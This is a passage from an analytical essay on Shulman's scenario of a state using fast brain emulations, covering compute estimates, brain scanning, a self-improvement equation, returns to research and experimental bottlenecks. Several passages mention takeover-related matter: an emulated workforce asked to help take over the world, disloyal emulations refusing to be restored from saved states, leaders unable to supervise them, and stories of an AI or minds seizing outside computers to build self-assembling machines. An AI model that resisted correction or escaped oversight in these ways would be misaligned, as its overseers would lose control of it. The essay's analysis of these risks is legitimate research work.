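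Running emulations faster doesn't ease this shortage, because the computing they need rises in proportion to their speed. If an emulation needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to run in real time, running just one a million times faster would take more than a third of the world's chips. If it needs 10¹⁹, the same speed-up would take about 3,700 times as many chips as exist.

The state couldn't solve the problem just by making more H100s. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so the 20,000 needed to run one emulation at five times real time would use up to about 14 million watts. Running 24 billion emulations at that speed would take roughly twice as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which shows that a much more efficient machine is possible.

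### Simpler neurons

The easiest way to reduce the computation needed is to use a simpler model of the neuron. The leaky-container neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly a hundred to a thousand times fewer than the detailed neurons need.

This only works if the missing detail doesn't matter. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) suggests that computing may be less of an obstacle than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough. But *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) says such simple neurons are almost certainly too unrealistic, even for insects. It estimates that a fruit fly would need 10⁹ operations a second, counting only signals between neurons. At its figure of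 about 1.2 million operations a second for each detailed neuron, the fly's 140,000 neurons would need around 170 times as much.

Experiments on small animals could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers could build both kinds of model from the same fly's wiring and see which better predicts the fly's behaviour in new situations. They would also need to test learning, because a simplification that is harmless in a ten-second test might cause an emulated worker to fail over ten years.

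Simpler neurons also don't reduce the memory needed for synapses, which take up most of the total. The fifteen chips in the bottom row of the table can hold only about one bit for every eighteen synapses in a human brain. To run an emulation on so few chips, a project would have to stop storing each synapse separately.

### Distillation

One way to do that is distillation, in which engineers run the full emulation, record what it does, and train a smaller neural network to do the same. They have far more data to train it on if they can divide the brain into regions and record all the spikes going in and out of each, rather than only what the emulated person says and does.

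The memo's author guesses that distillation could reproduce a few seconds of someone's behaviour with fairly little computation, but doubts that it could soon reproduce how a person learns and changes over years. The full emulation might have to live through those years to provide examples of such change. Running at five times real time, it would take two years to generate a decade of examples, although several copies could live through different decades at once.

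A distilled worker may be an imitation of the person rather than an emulation. That would matter to Shulman's state, which relies on its workers having exactly the same loyalties as the people it scanned. An imitation that was accurate in ordinary situations might behave differently when asked to help take over the world.

### Special chips

Hanson's millionfold figure makes most sense for chips designed to imitate neurons. These neuromorphic chips usually compute only when a spike arrives, which suits the brain's low firing rates. Zanichelli and colleagues report that IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point, a multi-chip system from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and about 1,300 to match the number of synapses.

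These machines get their efficiency partly by using simple neurons. Detailed neurons change continuously, even between spikes, so they are harder to run on a chip that computes only when an event occurs. The savings would also shrink if many neurons fired at once, because the machine would have to process a huge number of events. According to *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, chips whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture are more promising for detailed neurons. The paper also reports that a machine called SpiNNaker had run 80,000 simple neurons with 300 million synapses, and that with enough processors it could run up to a billion neurons in real time.

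A small network is also much easier to speed up than a whole brain. If it fits on one chip, its signals never have to cross a data centre, and the designers can give every neuron its own circuits. A fast chip with a few hundred neurons would support Hanson's claim about circuits without showing that 86 billion neurons could run at the same speed. The state in Shulman's scenario starts with whatever computers the world already has, so if it needs a new kind of chip, it first has to design and manufacture one.

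### When the software comes last

Everything so far has assumed today's stock of chips, but emulation may arrive decades from now. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered the effects of such a delay. Their argument is about machine intelligence in general and depends on whether the hardware or the software is ready last.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, researchers already know how to build an emulation and are waiting for a computer big enough to run it. The first emulation takes up an entire supercomputer, and the number of copies grows only as fast as people can make or buy more hardware. If software is last, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers struggle with the design. When they succeed, enough hardware for a large population already exists, and copies can fill it almost immediately. People often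 call this stock of computers a hardware overhang.

The second case is much better for Shulman's scenario and, at present, seems more likely for emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short companion to the longer report, says the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, with hardware and algorithms mattering less. According to Schons, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover only about half of them for a few minutes.

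Scanning is also far behind. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Imaging it produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Software traced the cells, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts then needed more than three and a half hours per neuron to correct the mistakes. At that rate, checking one human brain would take about 150 million person-years, or about 15% of Shulman's billion.

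Better software should remove most of that work. Schons thinks that new ways to enlarge brain tissue, label each neuron with its own colour and trace neurons automatically have made it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust had estimated up to 17 years and several billion dollars. Schons expects a working human emulation in the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

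The physical work is harder to shorten. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a type that is not yet both fast and detailed enough. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks regardless of the number of microscopes, and the process destroys the brain. To scan a hundred experts in a year, the state would need around 1.6 million microscopes, and the experts would have to be willing to die for the project. The state would probably start by scanning very few people, so its emulated researchers would be very alike.

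If software does come last, the size of the overhang depends on how many chips exist by then. In the forecasts that the memo uses, the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. With each emulation running at five times real time, the state needs 12 million times as many chips as the world will have at the end of 2026. At that growth rate, the stock would reach this level in about 19 years, around 2045, which is within the period in which Schons expects emulation to arrive. But the growth rate covers only two years and depends on rapidly rising spending, and it could not continue for two decades without enormous gains in energy efficiency.

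The overhang may also consist of the wrong kind of hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the peak computing speed of hardware has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, ten years would increase computing speed about 240-fold, memory speed about tenfold and connection speed about fivefold. Emulations depend heavily on memory and connection speed. Waiting for the software would therefore give the state many more copies, but might not make each copy much faster.

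## How emulated researchers could improve their own software

The world's chips could run about 10,000 real-time workers, and Shulman's state needs the equivalent of 120 billion. It could build more chips, but that takes time. It could also have the emulations research ways to make their own software more efficient. Each improvement would let the same chips run more researchers, who would look for the next improvement. Shulman wrote this loop as an equation in his November 2008 guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*.

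The post's scenario begins when running a copy of one of the project's engineers becomes cheaper than hiring a human. Shulman argued that from then on, the project is short of computing hardware rather than experts. A few thousand people of mixed ability had made good progress up to that point, so he expected millions of copies of the best of them to make far more, even with diminishing returns.

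### Shulman's equation

The equation has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing equipment the project has. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has h × e researchers at work, and they add to the stock of knowledge at that rate:

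ds/dt = h × e(s)

The notation e(s) means that efficiency depends on how much the project has learned. Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run. He didn't specify the form of e(s), and one reader asked in the comments for an explanation of the passage using equations.

The simplest way to relate efficiency, e, to the stock of knowledge, s, is a power law, e = k × s^a, where k is a constant and a measures how strongly efficiency responds to new knowledge. Each doubling of the stock of knowledge multiplies efficiency by 2^a, so efficiency quadruples if a is 2, doubles if a is 1 and rises by about 41 per cent if a is 0.5.

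If a is below 1, the workforce keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. With a at 0.5, for example, it eventually grows by about the same number of researchers every year. If a is exactly 1, knowledge and workforce both double at regular intervals. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date, as in Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings. Let T be the time the present researchers would need to double the stock of knowledge if their number never changed. The equation then reaches infinity after T/(a − 1), which is 2T if a is 1.5.

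No real project gets to infinity, because at some point the software is about as efficient as it can be and e stops rising. The number of researchers is then constant, so knowledge grows linearly, however fast it was growing before.

### Whether more hardware causes an explosion

Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require a different function e(s) for each amount of hardware, h. With much less hardware, self-improvement would "slow to a crawl", and with ten times more there would be an "immediate explosion".

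His equation doesn't have this property. A project with ten times as much hardware goes through exactly the same improvements in a tenth of the time. Steady doubling requires e = k × s whatever the hardware is, and h only affects how long each doubling takes. In general, each doubling of the workforce takes 2^((1−a)/a) times as long as the one before. This ratio doesn't depend on h, so a project whose research is slowing down will still slow down with ten times the hardware.

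To get Shulman's result, the equation needs another term, possibly for the human staff. If H people work alongside the emulations, the equation becomes ds/dt = H + h × e(s). Suppose the project employs 1,000 people and has enough hardware for ten emulations. Doubling the software's efficiency adds only ten researchers to about a thousand, and the emulations won't match the humans until efficiency has risen a hundredfold. If the project has hardware for 100,000 emulations, the same improvement almost doubles its workforce. This may be what Shulman had in mind, because he wrote that with little hardware, diminishing returns could cancel out the small gain from each improvement. But even with the added term, having little hardware only delays the explosion if a is above 1, and no amount of hardware causes one if a is below 1.

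A real tipping point appears if knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the stock is 5,000 researcher-years and a tenth of it becomes useless every year, perhaps because the design keeps changing. A project with 400 emulated researchers and no other staff would lose more knowledge than it gained. A project with 4,000 would gain more than it lost, and if a is above 1, the gap would keep widening until growth became explosive. Ten times as much hardware would then make the difference that Shulman described. He didn't mention knowledge going out of date, though, and the rate of loss here is only an illustration.

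The project could also increase h by earning money. Shulman suggested that fast emulations could make music, games and books, which the project would sell online through an existing company without saying who made them. The profits would pay for more hardware and research. In the comments, Hanson called this a basic economic confusion, because an owner who uses an emulation for research gives up the rent somebody else would have paid for it. That lost rent is a cost of the research, even if the emulation is cheap to run. Shulman replied that a project with the only cost-effective design gets a much higher return on research than anyone else, and would lose that advantage by selling the design. Hanson's point is correct as accounting, but it matters less for a government, which could take over the server farms and would not need to make a profit.

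### From five years to four hours

Suppose that 1,000 human researchers would take five years to double the stock of knowledge. The existing stock then represents 5,000 researcher-years of work. The project now starts 10 million emulated researchers running at human speed, which is at the low end of what Shulman had in mind. If none of their effort overlaps, they do another 5,000 researcher-years of work in about 4.4 hours.

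10,000 times as many researchers do only 100 times as much useful work if the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.5. The same doubling then takes about 18 days.

Ten million is a very generous starting point. With the design in the 2026 memo on emulation, it would take about a thousand times as many AI chips as the world will have at the end of 2026. The chips available then could run 2,000 emulations at five times human speed. Those emulations would need six months to double the stock of knowledge without crowding, or about eight and a half months with λ at 0.5.

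Doing a billion person-years of work in three days would take 120 billion workers. A project that started with 10 million would have to make its software 12,000 times more efficient to do this on the same hardware. The table shows how long that improvement would take if the power law held throughout and the researchers never had to wait for a test.

| a | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
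| 0.5 | 12 years | 1,000 years | 88,000 years |
| 1 | 1.7 days | 10 weeks | 11 years |
| 1.5 | 8 hours | 8 days | 9 months |
| 2 | 4 hours | 3 days | 12 weeks |

Crowding slows progress so much because it affects every round of improvement. It reduces how much the first 10 million researchers contribute, and then how much the extra researchers provided by each improvement contribute. With crowding, progress speeds up only if λ × a is above 1. The project could reduce this effect by using its efficiency gains to run the researchers faster instead of adding more of them, if the hardware allowed it.

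Shulman's figures for the loop were lower than his phrase "billions of person-years" suggests. In one of his comments, a private project gains "another order of magnitude of efficiency or so", and the guest post describes a workforce equal to tens or hundreds of millions of geniuses. That workforce is still far smaller than 120 billion, so the state in his scenario would need either many more rounds of improvement or much more hardware.

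### How much more efficient the software could get

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected *a* in the equation to be high for the first several orders of magnitude of savings and then to fall. He later explained that he was measuring the savings against a first emulation that would probably include far more detail than it needed.

The hardware estimates give some idea of how much the software could improve. A straightforward simulation with detailed neurons needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 14,000 times the lowest figure common in the literature, 10¹⁵. That factor fits Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" well and is slightly more than the 12,000-fold improvement the state needs. However, the memo's event-driven design already includes a factor of about 44, which leaves about 320. Most of that would be useless unless engineers also found a way to store the synapses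 in much less memory. The 12,000-fold improvement is therefore plausible only if the first 10 million emulations run on very wasteful software, which would require even more hardware at the start.

Yudkowsky doubted that people who didn't understand how the mind worked could achieve such savings. He thought the claim that you could emulate a whole bird was much weaker than the claim that you could make the emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how it flew. He argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it.

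The event-driven method is a good counterexample to the first part of Yudkowsky's argument. It saves work because most synapses are inactive most of the time, and a programmer can know that without knowing anything about thinking. His doubt is more convincing about the later savings, such as replacing detailed neurons with simple ones, because those require finding out which details matter to the mind. Engineers might be able to do that by trial and error, but it would take many trials.

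The equation includes the number of researchers but not upgrades to them. If Yudkowsky was right about upgrading, an upgraded researcher might achieve more than any number of the originals. A limit on e would then not limit research. Shulman made a similar point when he asked Hanson whether a million fast copies, with working brains to experiment on, couldn't write a superhuman AI by hand within a month.

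### Testing a changed mind

Some checks on whether a shortcut had damaged the emulation would be quick. If a new program's results match the old one's to the last digit, it can't have changed the mind. Many ordinary programming improvements preserve results this exactly, and the project could adopt them as soon as they worked.

A shortcut that changes the results slightly is harder to test, because the damage might show only after the emulation has run for a long time. For example, an emulation with simplified synapses might do well in an interview but be unable to remember a new colleague a month later. Yudkowsky worried about emulations "all slowly going insane in the same way". If a fault takes a year of subjective time to appear, the engineers have to run the altered emulation for a subjective year to find it, though a faster emulation gets through that year in less calendar time.

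| Length of test | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 subjective year | 73 days | 9 hours | 32 seconds |
| 10 subjective years | 2 years | 3.7 days | 5 minutes |

Extra copies let the project test thousands of changes at once and notice rarer faults, but they can't make a subjective year pass sooner. The tests also have to run one after another if each improvement builds on the one before. A 12,000-fold gain is between 13 and 14 doublings. If the project tested each doubling for one subjective year, 14 rounds would take about five days at a thousandfold speed-up and nearly three years at a fivefold speed-up. If each test took ten subjective years, a thousandfold speed-up would no longer be enough to finish within days, because the rounds would take seven weeks.

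The project could save time by adopting a change before its test had finished. If a fault appeared later, the engineers could restore everyone from an old saved state and lose only the work done since then. This seems a reasonable gamble for changes that might affect memory or concentration, but it is more dangerous for changes that might affect loyalty, because a disloyal workforce might not agree to be restored. Shulman wanted earlier versions of the emulations to check loyalty after every change.

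### The returns to research

Researchers now use a very similar model to ask whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an explosion of their own. Its main number is r, the returns to research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from Forethought, defines r as the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays at a steady rate if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. In Shulman's equation, r is a without crowding and λ × a with it.

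Davidson and colleagues compare this with the growth of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only about 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. The population has not doubled again since 2000. Davidson and colleagues expect any feedback loop to flatten eventually, because r falls below 1 as a technology approaches its physical limits.

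Nobody has estimated r for emulation software, since there are no working emulations to improve. The closest evidence comes from other software that has been improved to do the same job with less computing. Davidson and colleagues report estimates from the research group Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden put r for AI software overall at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They adjusted this figure down for limited computing power and up because better AI software also makes the systems more capable. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give about even odds that the software loop alone would make progress accelerate if people did nothing to slow it down.

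*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of gain in its model: greater efficiency, which lets each unit of computing power supply more AI research, and greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. An emulation can already do everything the scanned person could do at a desk, so it has no capability to gain in this sense. Unless the emulations learn to upgrade their own minds, estimates for efficiency alone are the better guide to Shulman's loop. Epoch AI's four efficiency estimates fall on both sides of 1, so the loop could speed up or slow down.

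Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Only one of the three 90 per cent intervals lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill wrote in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that work on the question so far had used flawed data and models.

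Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Their equation is dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. This is the same condition as r > 1, because r = λ/β.

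Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which would require the gains from collaboration to outweigh the losses from crowding. Most economists find that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ.

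Chan and colleagues also give reasons to think the estimates of r are wrong. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together over the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra computing power, which would make r too high. The estimates could instead be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers in a field, which could lead to errors in either direction.

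Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of progress and ask how it would change, whereas Shulman's project begins with a huge jump in its workforce, so it could achieve a great deal even if r were below 1. If a is 0.5 and there is no crowding, r is only 0.5, but 10 million researchers would still make their software a hundred times more efficient in about five weeks. They would then need almost a year to reach a thousandfold. Even a loop that is slowing down can therefore cause enormous changes before rivals have time to respond.

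### Computing power for experiments

All these calculations leave out the computers that researchers need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes four shortages that could weaken the loop for AI: human labour for tasks that AI can't do, and computing power for experiments, for running the AI researchers and for training new models. Emulations would largely avoid the shortages of labour and of computing power for training, because they start with a trained person's abilities. They would still need computing power to run and to test their ideas.

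Whether this shortage stops the loop depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of experiments by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, they eventually have nothing useful to do until more results come in.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu found that when σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar r > 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. They considered this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

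One study used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, a measure of how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The study estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

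Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure, the number of experiments a company could run at nearly full size. They did this because AI companies keep building larger models, and an experiment on a small model may not show what works on a large one. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

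Neither result is very reliable. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this proportion changed. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed and want companies to publish more data.

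The pessimistic result may also be less relevant to emulations. AI experiments need more computing power as the models grow, but the human brain stays the same size. If engineers make emulations ten times more efficient, the same computers can run ten times as many researchers and ten times as many test subjects. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when both inputs grow together, the condition for an explosion is again r > 1, whatever σ is. The project would have to divide its hardware between researchers and test subjects, but this would reduce its labour by only a constant fraction.

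The subjective time each test takes is therefore a bigger problem for an emulation project than the number of tests it can run. AI research has a similar delay. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more, and write that there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would hold back an explosion.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving systems would quickly become far more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that this idea "rests on undersupported growth assumptions".

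Part of the argument is about how to measure intelligence. According to the forum post *Summary*, which sets out Thorstad's case, exponential increases in computing power have usually produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on a chip has risen 33-millionfold in fifty years, but computers clearly haven't become 33 million times more intelligent, as they would have if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware.

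This is a serious objection to the view that a mind's intelligence doubles whenever its computing power does. Shulman's equation doesn't require that. If one computer can run one emulated engineer, 33 million such computers can run 33 million engineers, none of whom has to be cleverer than the person who was scanned. But with λ at 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found, 33 million engineers would do only about 32 times as much useful research as one. Crowding can therefore produce the same disappointing gains that Thorstad finds in chess programs.

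Thorstad also discusses an argument by Chalmers that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing was not very different from an average person, but his designs led to computers. If that is typical, a slightly better designer might produce a much better successor. For emulations, the example mainly supports choosing carefully whom to scan, because the state can copy someone like Turing without building anyone cleverer. It doesn't show that a better emulation would find the next improvement easier to make, which would have to be true for the loop to keep accelerating.

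The criticism that growth assumptions are unsupported applies to e(s) as much as to intelligence. Shulman gave no evidence for its shape, and estimates of r for other software vary widely on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested equations of this kind mostly on growth of a few per cent a year. Even a precise historical estimate of r might therefore be a poor predictor of what would happen if a project increased its research staff ten-thousandfold in an afternoon.

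## Which research can be compressed, and what has to wait

Improving an emulation's software is mostly desk work. Even the tests happen inside a computer, at whatever speed the emulations run. Most other research depends on cells, chemicals and human colleagues, which don't speed up when the researchers do. Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem, called Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

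Here p is the share of a project's time that the researchers spend thinking, and S is how many times faster they think. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If a project is half thinking and half waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the project's length.

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Total speed-up if S = 1,000 | Total speed-up if S = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
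|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 1.999998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.9999 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 99.99 | 100 |

Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speed-up makes the project in the bottom row about 10 per cent faster and hardly affects the other two. At a fivefold speed-up, which is about what today's chips might allow, the three projects would go 1.7, 3.6 and 4.8 times faster. Waiting therefore matters most for the very fast workers that Shulman had in mind.

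Suppose a project takes ten years, of which 99 per cent is thinking and 1 per cent is waiting that can't be sped up. The waiting takes 36 days, so the project can't finish in less than five weeks. To finish in three days, the original ten years could include at most three days of waiting, or 0.08 per cent. Even with no waiting, a thousandfold speed-up wouldn't be enough, because ten years of thinking would take 3.7 days.

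The formula treats p as fixed, but researchers can change it. People today run an experiment when that is easier than working out the answer. A team that could do a year's thinking in nine hours would plan the same project differently, with more analysis and fewer tests. The time saved would depend on how far thinking can replace experiments.

### Thinking against experiment

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *Thinkism* that thinking is a poor substitute for experiment. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that clever enough thinking could solve any problem. He criticises a story in which a superhuman AI, in its first days, takes over the internet's spare computers, works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better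 machines. That is about as fast as the infrastructure step in Shulman's scenario.

Kelly thinks this story confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading the literature alone, because biologists haven't done the necessary experiments. Those experiments take days, months or years, since they can't go faster than the cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that researchers will simulate cells, perhaps quickly, but they will still have to check the simulations against real cells, which takes calendar time.

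Yudkowsky makes the opposite case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). The stars begin to flicker at one bit per second, and after about six weeks humanity has received a picture of four million bits. The next picture arrives ten years later. The senders live in another universe and think far more slowly than people, so scientists have a decade to study each picture. By the third, they have a theory of the other universe's physics that predicts the later pictures well. Eventually they trick the aliens into giving them internet access, work for about a century on the aliens' version of protein folding, and get one of the aliens to mix the ingredients for self-assembling machines.

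Human scientists learn far less from their data than they could. In theory, each new bit can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

The scientists in the story are quite like Shulman's emulations, since they are clever humans with a great deal of time. Their plan takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. Nine people run the Earth for most of that time while everyone else is frozen, so the total is about 4.5 billion person-years. But to do that much work in three days, the nine would have to think about 60 billion times faster than normal. Emulations running a million times faster than humans would need 500 years to think for as long.

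The story is a good argument against assuming that today's rate of discovery is close to the limit for the data we have. It can't show how much more we could learn from real data, because Yudkowsky made up the data in the story. It also concerns physics, where a few simple laws explain a huge number of observations. Biology has many more facts that nobody could derive from simple laws.

Yudkowsky accepts that data reveals nothing about things it isn't correlated with, and Kelly's best examples are cases of this. The wiring of a particular brain is another. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that describing one brain's synapses takes about two million gigabytes. Researchers might infer some of this from the person's genes or from other people's brains, but much of it comes from a lifetime of experience, and no amount of thinking would reveal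 that part without a scan.

Kelly, on the other hand, shows only that some experiments are necessary and that each takes a certain time. He doesn't show how many of them have to happen one after another, which determines how long a project takes. So his prediction that there would be no instant discoveries even in the first year after superhuman AI is too strong. In some fields, the data needed for a discovery may already exist.

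Researchers can also save time by running experiments side by side. Suppose a design needs ten rounds of improvement, with four options to test in each round and a month for each test. A laboratory that does one round at a time needs 40 tests and ten months. A laboratory that tests every combination at once needs only a month, but must run about a million tests. If good thinking could rule out two of the four options in every round, it would need only about a thousand. Better thinking therefore makes parallel experiments more practical, although the laboratory still has to wait a month for the results.

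Simulation can be slower than the process it models. The appendix to the memo describes a simulation of about a thousand molecules in a dendritic spine, one of the tiny bumps on a neuron where synapses form. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about ten days on one machine, which is about 86,400 times slower than the living cell. Better algorithms could reduce the computing time enormously, and finding them is mostly desk work. Kelly's point about checking still applies, though, because researchers would have to compare the new simulation with real neurons before trusting it.

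### How long it would take to invent emulation

Brain emulation is itself an example of research that has to wait. The memo estimates how long the first human emulation would take if superhuman AI arrived tomorrow. The AI would do the planning and image analysis in almost no time, but it would still have to do three physical jobs, mostly one after another.

The project first has to find the rules by which neurons change as a person learns. Its laboratories grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure what has changed inside. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. This stage takes three to six months with one batch to find the rules and another to check them. If simulations don't help much, the project needs three or four batches, which take six to twelve months.

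Next, the team tests its methods by scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing the emulation's behaviour with the animal's. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan missed an important molecule, nobody could go back and look for it. The memo allows two to four months for the mouse work, which is enough for one or two attempts.

The human scan takes another two to four months, including several weeks of chemistry that extra equipment can't shorten. The laboratory cuts the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block spends about 12 hours setting in a gel and two hours swelling in water, then another 12 hours in the same treatment to swell it further. The laboratory then stains and images the blocks.

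These stages add up to seven to twenty months. The memo's very optimistic estimate is roughly six months, which requires good simulations, success at the first attempt and about $10 billion of equipment, but it says the work could easily take more than a year. On the memo's figures, a three-month scan needs about 64,000 microscopes, while the world makes only a few hundred comparable ones a year. To finish in six months, manufacturers would have to build the rest while the neurons were growing.

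Choosing measurements well could save this project billions of dollars, but not necessarily time. The memo estimates that a hundred million measurements of neurons would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, while a million would cost about $100 million. An AI that planned well might need only the million. But neurons in different dishes mature at the same time, so taking fewer measurements would shorten the project only if it also reduced the number of batches needed.

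Schons's optimistic forecast, which assumes no help from superhuman AI, is that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, about 22 years from now. Doing the same work in six to twelve months would be 22 to 44 times faster. By Amdahl's law, even if AI compressed roughly 95 to 98 per cent of the work almost to nothing, the project would still take six to twelve months. Thinking probably makes up a smaller share of the 22 years than that, since a field of fewer than 500 people spends much of that time waiting for money and staff.

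In Shulman's scenario, the state has finished this research before the scenario begins. Once it has accurate emulations, it can also do a lot of neuroscience on them instead of growing neurons. But it would still need months to add a new expert, because it would have to scan that person's brain. At a thousandfold speed-up, it would be quicker to have an existing emulation study the new subject.

### Waiting for messages and for people

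Fast workers also have to wait for each other's messages. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world. For an emulation sped up a millionfold, that is about 19 subjective hours, and the reply takes another 19. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the waits are longer.

| What the emulation waits for | Clock time | Subjective time at 1,000 times | Subjective time at 1,000,000 times |
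|---|---|---|---|
| Light crossing a 100-metre building | 0.33 microseconds | 0.33 milliseconds | 0.33 seconds |
| Light travelling 100 kilometres | 0.33 milliseconds | 0.33 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| Light travelling halfway round the world | 67 milliseconds | 67 seconds | 19 hours |
| A person who takes a minute to answer | 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| Neurons that take a month to mature | 30 days | 82 years | 82,000 years |

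At a millionfold speed-up, signal delays would make conversation slightly awkward for two emulations in the same building, and emulations on different continents would have to send written messages instead. A project with computers in several countries would do best to give each site its own subject, so that the sites rarely needed to consult each other.

Distance makes a millionfold speed-up less useful for teamwork, but it doesn't prevent a project from finishing in days. If two sites had to exchange a thousand questions and answers, each depending on the one before, the signals would take a little over two minutes in total. The owner could pause the workers while they waited and use the hardware for something else.

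Human beings cause much more serious delays. If officials had to make a thousand decisions in sequence, at five minutes each, they would need three and a half days, even without sleep. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration in technology, with people no faster than before, to a past century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. With a thousandfold acceleration, they would be awake for one minute a day.

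Shulman's state could avoid this delay by letting its emulations make nearly all the decisions. Its leaders would then learn what the emulations had done only after they had worked for months or years of their own time. Because the leaders couldn't supervise the work as it happened, the tests of loyalty would matter more.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics requires very little waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will speed up most in fields that researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. There are no emulated mathematicians to test this with, but AI systems produced two good examples in 2026.

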